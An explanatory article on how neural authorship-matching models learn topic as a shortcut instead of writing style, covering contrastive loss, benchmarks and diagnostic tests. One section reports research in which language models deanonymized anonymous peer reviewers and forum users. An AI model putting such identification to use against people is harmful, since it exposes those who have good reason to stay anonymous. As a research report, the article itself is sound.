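# Topical shortcuts in neural text matching and the case for cross-genre training

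## What is text matching, and when does topic become a shortcut?

Text matching means scoring a pair of texts for some relation between them. For example, a search engine scores how well a web page answers a question, and an investigator's software compares an anonymous letter with a suspect's emails to assess whether the same person wrote them. Most current systems learn the relation from examples. Developers collect pairs that match and pairs that don't, then adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two.

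Subject matter plays a different part in search and authorship matching. A search system takes a query that expresses what somebody wants to know and returns documents in order of their relevance to it (Xu, Mo and colleagues, *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*, 2025). A page on the right subject may still fail to answer the question, but a page on the wrong subject almost always fails, so a shared topic is usually part of what the searcher wants. Authorship matching has a different goal, since the same author can write about curtains and earthquakes, and two different authors can both write about curtains. A model that relies on subject to match authors is using a topical shortcut, which can work well as long as writers keep to their usual subjects but leads to errors when they change.

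Authorship analysis has two main tasks. In authorship attribution, an analyst looks for a text's author among a set of candidates, often by ranking candidate documents. In authorship verification, the analyst decides whether one person wrote both of two texts.

### Who matches texts by author

Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trace authorship attribution back at least to 1440, when Lorenzo Valla exposed the *Donation of Constantine* as a forgery by studying its text. Their later examples are the disputed authorship of *The Federalist Papers* and the Unabomber investigation. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, add plagiarism detection and identity linking. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*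 (2025) points out that forensic cases are hard partly because they often involve several possible authors and little reference writing.

The same methods can identify people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. The model named the reviewer for 55% of them, working from one review at a time without web search or a list of candidates. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 Hacker News forum users whose real identities they knew, removed the direct identifiers from their profiles, and had a language-model agent try to find them on the web. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly.

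The agent in that second experiment relied largely on what people had disclosed about their careers and interests. This is good evidence if the goal is to identify someone by any available means. Subject matter is a shortcut only when the intended signal is something else, and in most research on authorship matching, the intended signal is how a person writes.

### Topic, genre and authorial style

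Topic is what a text is about, and it is looser than content. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, treat two utterances as having the same content only if they paraphrase each other, whereas two utterances about personal hobbies share a topic even if they say different things. Genre is the conventional kind of text, such as a news report, a product review or a forum post.

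Authorial style is harder to define. Wang (2026), in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, uses the term for the choices of wording, construction and punctuation that a writer repeats across texts. For example, one person writes "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" where another would write "We could not find the right care-giver for her", which means nearly the same thing. If each writer consistently prefers that sort of phrasing, an analyst can measure the pattern.

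In practice the three overlap a good deal. A writer whose available texts are all about theatre will seem to use the letter pair "th" unusually often, and a model that counts letter pairs may then attribute other people's texts about theatre to that writer. Genre has a similar effect. In an early experiment that Wang reviews, one writer's literary criticism and crime fiction differed in their use of common words, while crime fiction by different writers grouped together. Style also shifts with subject. Wegmann and colleagues observe that people may write more formally about their careers than about their hobbies. Even test designers cannot always separate the terms. The organisers of PAN, a long-running series of authorship competitions, classified fan fiction by the fictional world it borrows, treating that world as the subject matter, and described it as "a mixture of topic and literary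 genre".

No list of features is therefore purely stylistic. The workable approach is to look for habits that persist when topic and genre change. A cross-genre test serves this purpose by taking the two texts of every true match from different genres.

### Shortcut learning

The general fault is well known in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star is at the top right or bottom left of the image and every moon is in one of the other two corners, so the network could use either shape, as intended, or position. It learns to use position, so it does well on test images with the same arrangement but no better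 than guessing once the shapes are moved. The paper also cites a classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

Topic becomes a shortcut when matching pairs in the training data share a subject more often than non-matching pairs do, and the relation the developers care about does not depend on subject. Search data meet the first condition but mostly not the second. Authorship data can easily meet both, because people tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly.

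### A curtain tie-back and an earthquake

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with four documents from HRS1, the long-document part of the HIATUS Research Sets (HRS). For these test collections, recruited authors each wrote in several genres. The query is the text of unknown authorship, the needle is a candidate document by the same author, and a distractor is a candidate by someone else.

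| Role | Author | Genre | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A | Instructions | How to Make a Curtain Tie-Back |
| Needle | A | News | Earthquakes in Turkey and Syria |
| Distractor 1 | B | Instructions | How to make a homemade rug |
| Distractor 2 | C | News | Media Reportage on Conflict (Russia & Ukraine) |

The rug instructions can score high because they resemble the query. Like the curtain text, they explain how to do a household craft, and the two texts probably share a fair amount of vocabulary. A model that matches texts by subject will rank the rug instructions well above the earthquake report.

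The conflict report resembles the needle instead. It can mislead a model that no longer expects the right answer to look like the query. Such a model may reject the rug instructions and still have no basis for choosing between two news pieces about disasters abroad, unless it has learned something about how author A writes. The opening lines offer little help to a human reader either. The earthquake piece contains the odd phrase "of the degree of 7.8", which might look like a personal quirk, but the rug instructions also contain an odd phrase, "time costly". A model has more text to work with than the opening lines, since every document in HRS1 has at least 350 words.

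### Retrievers and rerankers

Much of the design depends on the need to search tens of thousands of candidates quickly. Almost all large search systems work in two stages, and Agarwal and colleagues applied the same approach to authorship.

The first stage is a retriever, or bi-encoder, which turns each document separately into a vector (a long list of numbers). In their system, a language model produces one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), the program averages these vectors, and a further learned step compresses the average. To score two documents, the program multiplies their vectors entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product). A higher score means the documents are more likely to have the same author.

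The second stage is a reranker, or cross-encoder. It reads the query and one candidate together and produces a single score, so it can compare the two texts in detail. This is more accurate but takes far more computation. One of the HRS1 test splits has 119 queries and 34,370 candidates. The retriever processes each of these 34,489 documents once, while a reranker that scored every pairing would have to process about 4.1 million pairs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rerank only the retriever's top 100 candidates for each query, or 11,900 pairs, and the reranker cannot recover a needle that the retriever leaves outside the top 100.

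### Contrastive training

Both stages learn by contrastive training, which raises the scores of matching pairs relative to non-matching pairs. The matching text is the positive and the non-matching texts are the negatives. For one query document, the loss that Agarwal and colleagues use, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$
L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i/\tau}}
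$$

where:

- $s_+$ is the model's score for the query paired with the positive, here another text by the same author;
- $k$ is the number of negatives, here texts by other authors;
- $s_i$ is the model's score for the query paired with negative number $i$, and the sign $\sum$ adds up one term for each negative;
- $\tau$ (tau), the temperature, is a positive number that sets how sharply differences in score count;
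- $e$ is the constant 2.718..., and raising it to a power (taking the exponential) makes every term positive, while $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The fraction is the positive's share of the total. When it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0.

Suppose the positive scores 0.6, two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 3, so the positive's share is 73% and the loss is 0.32. If training brings the closer negative down from 0.5 to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.055. The other negative hardly matters, because training pushes each negative down in proportion to its share of the total, and the closer one's share is about 55 times as large at the start. This is why developers look for hard negatives, which are non-matching texts that look similar to the query. A hard positive is a matching text that looks dissimilar, such as a piece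 by the same author on a distant topic.

Negatives often take little work to collect. Agarwal and colleagues train their retriever on batches with two documents from each of $N$ authors. Each document serves once as the query, with the same author's other document as the positive and the remaining $2N-2$ documents as negatives. The training loss is the average over all $2N$ queries. With 16 authors, each query has one positive and 30 negatives.

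Search models commonly learn from the same formula, with different labels. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) presents it with a passage relevant to the query as the positive and irrelevant passages as the negatives. The formula doesn't refer to style or relevance, so any property of the texts that raises the positive's score above the negatives' scores will lower the loss.

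### Measures of success

Success@8 is the share of queries with at least one needle among the eight top-ranked candidates, whether that needle ranks first or eighth. It suits attribution, where an analyst might be willing to read eight documents but not thousands.

Verification needs other measures because each pair has a yes-or-no answer. AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-author pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Wegmann and colleagues chose AUC because it does not require a cut-off between "same author" and "different author", and their similarity scores have no natural one.

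F1 does require a cut-off. It combines precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, with recall, the share of true matches that the system finds:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}
$$

The Hacker News agent that Lermen and colleagues tested made 251 identifications, of which 226 were right, so its precision was 90%. It had 338 people to find, so its recall was 67% and its F1 was 0.77. A system cannot get a high F1 by naming only the one person it is sure of, or by claiming a match for everybody.

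Agarwal and colleagues ran two ordinary search methods on HRS1 and on HRS2, which has medium-length documents. Neither method was trained on authorship, so their results indicate how well a ranker can do on these tests using subject matter alone. BM25, which scores documents by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, had a Success@8 of 0.0% on both collections. SBERT, a neural network that compares texts by meaning, scored 0.2% on HRS1 and 0.7% on HRS2. A random ordering of 34,370 candidates with one correct match would put the match in the top eight about 0.02% of the time.

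## Why does training teach a model to match by topic?

In ordinary training data, writers mostly return to their usual subjects and two randomly chosen authors rarely share one, so a model can separate most matching pairs from most non-matching pairs by comparing topics. It learns to do this before it learns to compare style, because topic is the stronger clue in the data and pretrained language models already represent it well. Ranking by topic fails on the HIATUS collections, whose authors wrote in several genres, because a true match there seldom resembles the query.

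### How much a topic reveals about its author

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, explain the problem by comparing two probabilities. $P(T)$ is how common topic $T$ is among all the texts, and $P(T \mid A)$ is how common it is among the texts of author $A$. If the two are equal, the topic gives no information about whether $A$ wrote a text. If they differ, Bayes' rule gives the size of the clue:

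$$
\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T)}
$$

On a website where a tenth of all film reviews are about action films, one reviewer might write 1% of the reviews and cover only action films. For this reviewer, $P(T \mid A)$ is 1 and $P(T)$ is 0.1, so the chance that an anonymous action review is theirs is 10% instead of 1%. A model trained on the site could learn to associate car chases with this reviewer. It would then make mistakes when the reviewer covered a romantic comedy or a colleague covered an action film. Researchers could not tell from these errors alone whether the model had missed the reviewer's style or had followed the topic, so Altakrori and colleagues designed a test that switches topics between authors.

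Real collections have the same imbalance. The writers in the *Guardian* newspaper corpus that Altakrori and colleagues used mostly keep to one topic. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) also traces the shortcut to authors' recurring themes. According to Wang, same-author pairs in the PAN competition data are closer in topic than different-author pairs, and the different-author pairs that models wrongly match tend to be about similar topics.

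In academic writing, topic can be a strong clue to authorship. Desai and colleagues gave a language model, Opus 5.5, the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name a senior and an early-career researcher who worked on each topic. For 53% of the papers, at least one of the two names was a co-author. The model did better with the full text, but that adds both more subject matter and more of the authors' style.

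Taking the two passages from different papers weakens the topical clue but doesn't remove it. In *HALvest-Contrastive*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared each four-sentence query passage from an academic paper with two others, one by the same authors and one by other authors in the same discipline. The word-matching method BM25 chose the right passage 79.26% of the time when it could come from the same paper as the query, and 68.36% of the time when it had to come from a different paper, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

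### A worked example

Suppose a model can observe only whether two texts share a topic and whether they share one habit of style, such as a preference for semicolons. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its frequency in same-author pairs divided by its frequency in different-author pairs. An observation is evidence for a shared author if its ratio is above 1, and evidence against if its ratio is below 1.

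| Feature | Agrees in same-author pairs | Agrees in different-author pairs | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 80% | 2% | 40 | 0.20 |
| Style habit | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |

Assume also that the two features are independent within each kind of pair, so that their ratios can simply be multiplied. Now take two candidates for the same query:

- The true author has written about a new topic, and the style habit matches. The combined ratio is 0.20 × 2, or about 0.41.
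- A stranger has written about the query's topic, and the style habit does not match. The combined ratio is 40 × 0.57, or about 23.

The stranger scores 56 times as high as the true author. Contrastive training pushes a model towards these scores. If exactly one candidate in a group is the true match, and all were equally likely beforehand, each candidate's probability of being the match is its likelihood ratio divided by the sum of all the ratios. The fraction in the contrastive loss has the same form, so the loss is lowest when each candidate's exponential is proportional to its likelihood ratio. A model that ranks the stranger first has therefore learned its training data correctly, but those data do not represent the cases that matter, in which the author has changed topic.

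If we change one number, so that topic agrees in 2% of same-author pairs, just as it does in different-author pairs, both ratios for topic become 1. The true author then scores 2 and the stranger 0.57, so the ranking depends only on style.

Treating style and topic as independent is a simplification, because style shifts with topic. Wang cites a study of two Greek newspaper writers in which topic significantly affected the use of four of ten frequent function words, the grammatical words that analysts often use to measure style.

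### Why topic comes first

The example also indicates how quickly the model learns to use topic and style. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of topic agreement and style agreement, with both weights at zero before training. At that point, increasing a weight lowers the loss at a rate proportional to the gap in agreement between the two kinds of pair. The gap is 78 percentage points for topic (80 minus 2) and 30 for style (60 minus 30), so the first training step raises the topic weight 2.6 times as much as the style weight.

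The shortcut then removes most of the reason to learn anything else. With one negative per query, the average loss in this example works out as follows:

| What the model uses | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.69 |
| Style only | 0.60 |
| Topic only | 0.17 |
| Topic and style | 0.15 |

Learning the style habit lowers the loss by about 0.09 if the model uses no other evidence, but by only 0.02 if it already uses topic. Real writers have many habits, which together could be much stronger evidence than the single one here. The model would still have to find them, and each would lower the loss less once topic was enough to decide most of the pairs.

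### Why easy negatives contribute little

A stranger who writes about something else is an easy negative, because a model that compares topics already gives that pair a low score. Such pairs hardly change the model, as the gradient of the loss shows. The gradient measures how much the loss changes when a score changes, and so how strongly training acts on that score. With $Z$ for the denominator of the fraction in the contrastive loss, the loss for one query is

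$$
L = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log Z
$$

and its derivative with respect to the score of negative number $i$ is

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{Z}
$$

Apart from the constant $1/\tau$, this is the negative's share of the total. Suppose a query has 30 negatives and the temperature is 0.1. If the positive scores 0.6 and every negative scores 0, the positive has 93% of the total and each negative has 0.23%. Training then has almost nothing left to correct, even if the model matches only by topic.

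If one of those negatives is instead a text by a different author on the query's topic, and it also scores 0.6, then it and the positive each get 48% of the probability. Training pushes this negative's score down about 400 times as strongly as that of any other negative. The model cannot separate the two texts by topic, so it has to find some other difference, which could be style.

Kulumba and colleagues, who derive this gradient, count it as an advantage of the loss. For a network fresh from general language training, the hardest negatives are usually those on the query's topic, so training concentrates on them without anyone having to select them. This works only if the batch contains such negatives. If each random negative has a 2% chance of sharing the query's topic, about 45% of queries will have at least one among 30, so large random batches counter the shortcut only partly. Kulumba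 and colleagues therefore take a negative from the query's own discipline, although using only negatives that resemble the query can mislead a reranker in another way.

An older alternative, the triplet loss, compares one positive with one negative and requires only that the positive score higher by a fixed margin. Once the pair meets the margin, the gradient is zero, so an easy negative contributes nothing. A negative can also be easy for reasons other than topic. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* points out that when training data contains several languages, a model can reject a different author's text simply because it is not in the query's language, and the pair then yields a negligible update.

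### Where the model starts

Developers usually build a text-matching network from a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. The vectors this model produces, called embeddings, reflect topic more than style. Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, measured this difference using two French books. In *Exercices de style*, Raymond Queneau tells one story about a bus journey in many styles. In *Nouvelles en trois lignes*, Félix Fénéon reports on crimes, politics and much else in one consistent, ironic style. The researchers took 73 texts from each book, in French and in English translation, and computed embeddings with 12 models. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and measured the average distance of each group's texts from the group's centre.

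Fénéon's texts, which vary in topic, were more spread out than Queneau's, which vary in style, for 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 of the 12 in English. Other differences between the two authors could explain this, so Icard and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's stories in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's reports in Queneau's various styles. This gave them groups in which topic, style, both or neither varied. Varying the topic increased the spread in nearly every comparison. Varying the style increased it for all 12 models when the topics also varied, but less reliably when every text was about the bus journey. In English, it then reduced the spread significantly for six models.

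The embeddings thus contain some information about style, but topic has the larger and steadier effect. The size of the difference may not carry over to emails or forum posts, since each group had only 73 texts, all of them literary. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) compared Proust, Céline and Yourcenar with a reference corpus and found only weak correlations between stylistic features and the spread of the embeddings. The highest, 0.212, was for the frequency of names of people, places and organisations, which depends heavily on what a text is about. Differences in topic may confound such results, according to the study.

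### An experiment with Bible translations

None of this proves that a trained model will ignore style when topic is available. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, tested that directly by controlling how well content predicted the right answer. They trained a neural network, RoBERTa-large, to recognise which of two English Bible translations a passage of five verses came from. Both translations cover the same material, so the researchers could decide how many passages the two had in common in the training data. They defined the overlap as

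$$
\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}
$$

where:

- $S$ is the translation and $C$ is the passage, regardless of its wording;
- $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the translation before one knows anything about the text;
- $I(C;S)$, the mutual information, is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which passage it is.

The overlap is the share of each translation's passages that the other also supplies. At an overlap of 0, the two translations supply different passages, so a model can find the answer from content alone. When the overlap is 1, the passages are the same and the model has to rely on the wording.

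| Overlap in training | Accuracy when content predicts the translation | Accuracy when content does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained without overlap did little better than guessing when content no longer predicted the translation. The one trained with full overlap stayed near 87% in both tests, so the passages contained enough style to learn from. A developer who tested each classifier only on data like its own training data would have seen 94.9% for the first and 86.7% for the second, and would have wrongly chosen the first.

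No test passage appeared in training, so the classifier cannot have reached 94.9% by memorising passages. Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages in sequence, which probably gave each translation a different stretch of the Bible, with different people and events for the classifier to recognise.

The shortcut did not always replace style completely. With five translations, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, the accuracy of a classifier trained without overlap fell from 96.0% to 52.1%. That is still well above chance, so it must have learned something about wording, but far less than a classifier trained with full overlap, which reached 79.2% on the same test. The experiment covered only one network and translators of one book, and telling translations apart is a different task from matching authors. But it does isolate the cause, because the researchers changed only how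 they divided up the passages.

Liu and colleagues also checked how much content remained in the classifiers' internal vectors by testing whether a simple matching program could use them to find the same passage in another translation. At the start of training, the program succeeded about equally often for every classifier, because all began as the same pretrained network. After 20 passes through the training data, the program succeeded less than 20% of the time for the classifier trained with full overlap, but still more than 80% of the time for the one trained without any.

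## How can one tell whether a model or a benchmark relies on topic?

A high score on ordinary test data does not show whether a model relies on topic, because the shortcut usually works there too. In the Bible experiment, the classifier that depended on content scored higher as long as the test data resembled its training data. Researchers therefore build tests in which topic and authorship point to different answers, or they remove one of the two from the texts and measure how much worse the model does. To check a benchmark, they run a method on it that can use little besides topic. If that method does well, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a model recognizes style.

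### Swapping the authors' topics

In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori and colleagues arranged their data so that topic pointed to the wrong authors. They took 12 *Guardian* writers at a time and divided them into two groups of six. In the training articles, the first group might write only about politics and the second only about society. In the test articles, the groups swap topics, so an article about society by a writer in the first group has the same topic as all of the second group's training articles.

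If a classifier in this design names the wrong member of the author's own group, topic cannot be the reason, because everyone in that group had the same training topic. If it names someone in the other group, it may have relied on topic. The researchers ran 100 random arrangements of authors and topics. They also ran the same methods on an ordinary cross-topic test, in which the test topics are new but no topic is tied to particular authors.

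| Method | Correct in the swap | Wrong author, own group | Wrong author, other group | Correct in the ordinary cross-topic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 71.0% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 77.7% |
| BERT author profiles | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 71.1% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 7.7% |

Part-of-speech sequences record only the grammatical types of a text's words, such as an adjective followed by a noun. For the author profiles, the researchers trained a separate copy of the language model BERT on each writer's articles and attributed a text to the writer whose copy predicted it best. The two methods are equally accurate in the ordinary test, but their accuracy differs by 20 points after the swap.

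Because 6 of the 11 wrong authors belong to the other group, a method that ignored topic would make about 55% of its errors there by chance. The actual share is 59% for part-of-speech sequences, 79% for word sequences and 82.5% for the BERT profiles, so topic explains few of the errors with part-of-speech sequences but many of those with the other two.

Swaps can lower scores by more than this. Wang cites an experiment with fan fiction in which the score of a classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6% when each author's test texts came from a domain absent from that author's training texts.

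A swap requires authors who have written about both topics, and it trains a new classifier on data in which topic perfectly predicts the author. It therefore measures how easily a method learns to rely on topic, which may differ from how much a finished model does so in normal use. The *Guardian* writers also had only about ten articles per topic, too few to show how networks trained on thousands of authors behave.

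### Choosing between style and content

Wegmann and colleagues describe a test for finished models called STEL-or-Content. The model receives a sentence, such as an informal one, and two candidates. One candidate is also informal but about something else, and the other is a formal paraphrase of the given sentence. The model passes if its vector for the informal candidate is closer to its vector for the given sentence.

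The items come from an older test, STEL, which covers four contrasts: formal or informal, complex or simple, with or without contractions, and with or without digits in place of letters. In STEL, the model must match two sentences to two others by style, and content cannot help because the two pairs are unrelated in content. Comparing results on the two tests shows whether a model lacks information about style or has that information but gives it less weight than content.

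The second explanation fits RoBERTa, a general language model without authorship training. It was right on 80% of the STEL items but only 5% of the STEL-or-Content items. The best model that Wegmann and colleagues trained reached 42% on the STEL-or-Content items, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On contractions, that model was right 99% of the time when content could not interfere and 4% of the time when content favored the wrong answer. Its results for formality were much closer, at 81% and 69%.

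A high score on this test would not prove that a model recognises style. A program that always picks the candidate with fewer words in common with the given sentence would get most items right, because the wrong candidate is a paraphrase and usually repeats many of those words. Wegmann and colleagues warn of this and give two reasons to think that their best model does something better. Its AUC for authorship verification stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 whether the different-author texts came from the same conversation, the same forum or anywhere in the data, whereas a model that merely penalised shared content should have varied more. It also got 71% of the original STEL items right.

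That 71% is lower than the untrained network's 80%, so training may have made the model less sensitive to style. Part of the drop could be an artefact. The researchers inspected 55 complexity items that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and found 50 of them ambiguous. Even a perfect model may also score below 100%, because STEL guarantees only which sentence of a pair is more formal. The "formal" paraphrase can therefore occasionally be closer in style to the given sentence than the "informal" candidate is.

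### When author recognition and content independence diverge

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 models on 96 datasets. Its measure of content independence extends STEL-or-Content to more kinds of style. It scores authorship retrieval by mean reciprocal rank. A query earns 1 if the first needle is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on, and the score is the average over all queries. *STEB* also measures verification on pairs of differing difficulty, where topic can help with only the easy pairs.

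| Model | Retrieval | Content independence | Verification AUC, easy pairs | Verification AUC, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.64 | 10.57 | 86.60 | 61.23 |
| CISR | 45.87 | 32.31 | 79.39 | 65.56 |
| StyleDistance | 49.61 | 44.23 | 75.52 | 62.18 |
| mStyleDistance | 20.04 | 38.32 | 60.49 | 50.53 |

All scores are multiplied by 100, so LUAR's content independence is 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1 and CISR's is 0.323. LUAR was trained on Reddit posts, with texts by the same user as positives. Wegmann and colleagues trained CISR to tell apart authors in the same conversation. StyleDistance was trained on synthetic examples that separate style from topic, and mStyleDistance is its multilingual version.

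LUAR has by far the best retrieval score and the worst content independence of the four. The retrieval tests probably reward finding authors by their subjects to some extent, since all-mpnet-base-v2, a general model for comparing meaning, scored 48.99 on them without any training on authorship, which is higher than CISR. But LUAR is almost 29 points ahead of that model, so it must use something more than ordinary similarity of meaning. On the hard pairs, where topic doesn't help, LUAR is still well above the chance level of 50 and only about four points behind CISR.

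A low content-independence score therefore means that content outweighs style when the two conflict. It does not measure how much of a model's success in retrieval comes from content. The conflict is also extreme, because the wrong candidate has the same content as the given text, and two authors in a real collection rarely write the same thing.

The results for mStyleDistance show that a model can ignore content and still miss the habits that distinguish one writer from another. mStyleDistance is more independent of content than CISR, yet it has the lowest retrieval score in the table and does no better than guessing on the hard pairs. Many content-independence items test broad contrasts such as formality, and two informal writers may differ in ways that these items do not test.

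According to Rivera Soto and colleagues, StyleDistance had trained on two of the eleven datasets used to compute the content-independence score. Without those two, its lead over CISR shrinks from about 12 points to about 2.

### Removing content from training, or style from the query

Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, studied the design behind LUAR, which they call UAR, by masking words in the training texts. In the stronger version, they replaced every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb with a placeholder, which removed nearly half of all tokens. They then tested the models on unmasked texts from Reddit, Amazon reviews and fan fiction.

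Retrieval mostly became slightly worse, but it improved for some combinations of training and test data. Models trained on fan fiction did better on all three kinds of text when the researchers had masked only nouns, and also when they had masked only proper nouns, such as the names of characters and places. Proper nouns make up about 35% of the nouns in the fan fiction, compared with 22% on Reddit and 20% in the Amazon reviews.

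The experiment shows that a network can learn to match authors with much of the content missing. It is weaker evidence about a network trained on the full text, which may still rely on content, as the Bible classifier did. Masking also leaves some clues to the subject in the text, and models trained on masked texts can learn to use them.

The second experiment reverses the intervention. An automatic paraphraser rewrote the queries sentence by sentence to try to change their style but keep their meaning, while the candidate texts stayed the same. If a model matches authors by style, its retrieval score, a mean reciprocal rank from 0 to 1, should fall sharply. SBERT, which matches texts by meaning, served as a baseline.

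| Texts | UAR, original queries | UAR, paraphrased queries | SBERT, original queries | SBERT, paraphrased queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

Paraphrasing removed about 90% of UAR's score on Reddit and Amazon, but only 57% on fan fiction. SBERT's score fell less in every case. UAR therefore depends heavily on the author's wording, though on fan fiction it also uses features that paraphrasing preserves, which is consistent with the many names there.

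A paraphraser that garbled the meaning would produce the same fall. Wang and colleagues checked for this with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Their paraphrases scored about the same as pairs that human judges had accepted, and queries whose meaning had changed more did not fall noticeably further in the rankings. A harder problem is that a model may need topic and style together. If it ranks a candidate highly only when both match, removing style will ruin the model's score even though the model also relies on topic. A large fall is therefore evidence that the model uses style, but it does not show how much the model uses topic.

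The same ambiguity affects a finding about scale. Wang and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with models trained on about 100,000, 1 million and 5 million authors. The original scores rose from 0.188 to 0.263 and 0.293, and the loss from paraphrasing grew from 0.169 to 0.237 and 0.261. They infer that better attribution comes at least partly from greater sensitivity to style. But the loss stayed nearly constant as a share of the original score, at 90%, 90% and 89%. Training on more authors increased the part of the score that depends on wording, but the results show no sign that the balance between style and content shifted.

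Training on more authors also made the model worse at a different task, telling apart broad styles such as song lyrics, tweets and Shakespeare. The model trained on the fewest authors did best, and the one trained on the most did worst. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that has learned finer differences between individuals is less suited to grouping texts into broad categories. A test of broad style can therefore rank models in the opposite order from a test of author recognition.

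### What a "cross-topic" label guarantees

Benchmarks need the same scrutiny. Many verification models have trained and competed on fan fiction from the PAN competitions, where a text's domain is its fandom, the fictional world it borrows, such as Harry Potter. PAN's *Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution 2018* (2018) acknowledges that the narrower term "cross-fandom" would describe the task more accurately than "cross-domain". In the 2020 competition, the training data included the test texts' authors and fandoms. *Overview of the cross-domain authorship verification task at PAN 2021* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test, with unseen authors in a new domain. The best system still reached an AUC of 0.99, according to Wang's survey.

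Fandoms that are new to a model can still share topics with its training data. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) drew random sets of 70 fandoms from the PAN data and divided each set into training and test fandoms. Some splits put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data, or divided *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* between the two. These pairs have different labels but largely the same characters and settings, an overlap the researchers call topic leakage.

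To reduce it, they chose fandoms that were as unlike one another as possible. They represented each fandom by the average of its texts' SBERT vectors and started with the one least similar to the rest. They then repeatedly added the fandom with the lowest leakage score,

$$
l_i = \text{mean}(S_i) \times \max(S_i)
$$

where $S_i$ contains the similarities between fandom $i$ and all the fandoms chosen so far. The maximum is there because a fandom can be unlike most of the others and still be nearly identical to one of them. In the resulting set, the most similar pair of training and test fandoms had a similarity of 0.872, compared with 0.971 for the two X-Men fandoms.

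Sawatphol and colleagues also built TopicFit, a model meant to work only if topic gives the answer away. It masks the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical, and measures how similar the remaining words of the two texts are. Its AUC was 0.961 on the random sets and 0.950 on the controlled set, which was designed to prevent leakage. The researchers trained LUAR, a neural network built to recognise authors, on the same data with all the words available, and it scored 0.964 on both kinds of set. Even on the controlled set, then, a model restricted largely to content words came within 0.014 of LUAR.

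The selection method could not have solved this problem, because it makes the training fandoms unlike the test fandoms but does not change the pairs within the test. TopicFit compares the two texts of a pair with each other, so it doesn't need to have seen their fandom before. It succeeds whenever texts by the same author share more content words than texts by different authors, which is likely in the PAN data because same-author pairs there are closer in topic. Style may explain some of this success, since the words that remain after masking can include a writer's favourite adverbs or unusual spellings. Still, an AUC of 0.95 is too high to treat the benchmark as a test of style alone.

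This also limits the topic shortcut test that Sawatphol and colleagues propose. In that test, a developer trains and tests a model on both kinds of set and treats the difference in score as a sign that the model relies on topic. TopicFit, which should show the largest possible effect, lost only 0.022 on their overall score, the average of four measures, and LUAR lost 0.002. Such a small difference could mean that a model ignores topic, or that topic remains almost as useful on the controlled set.

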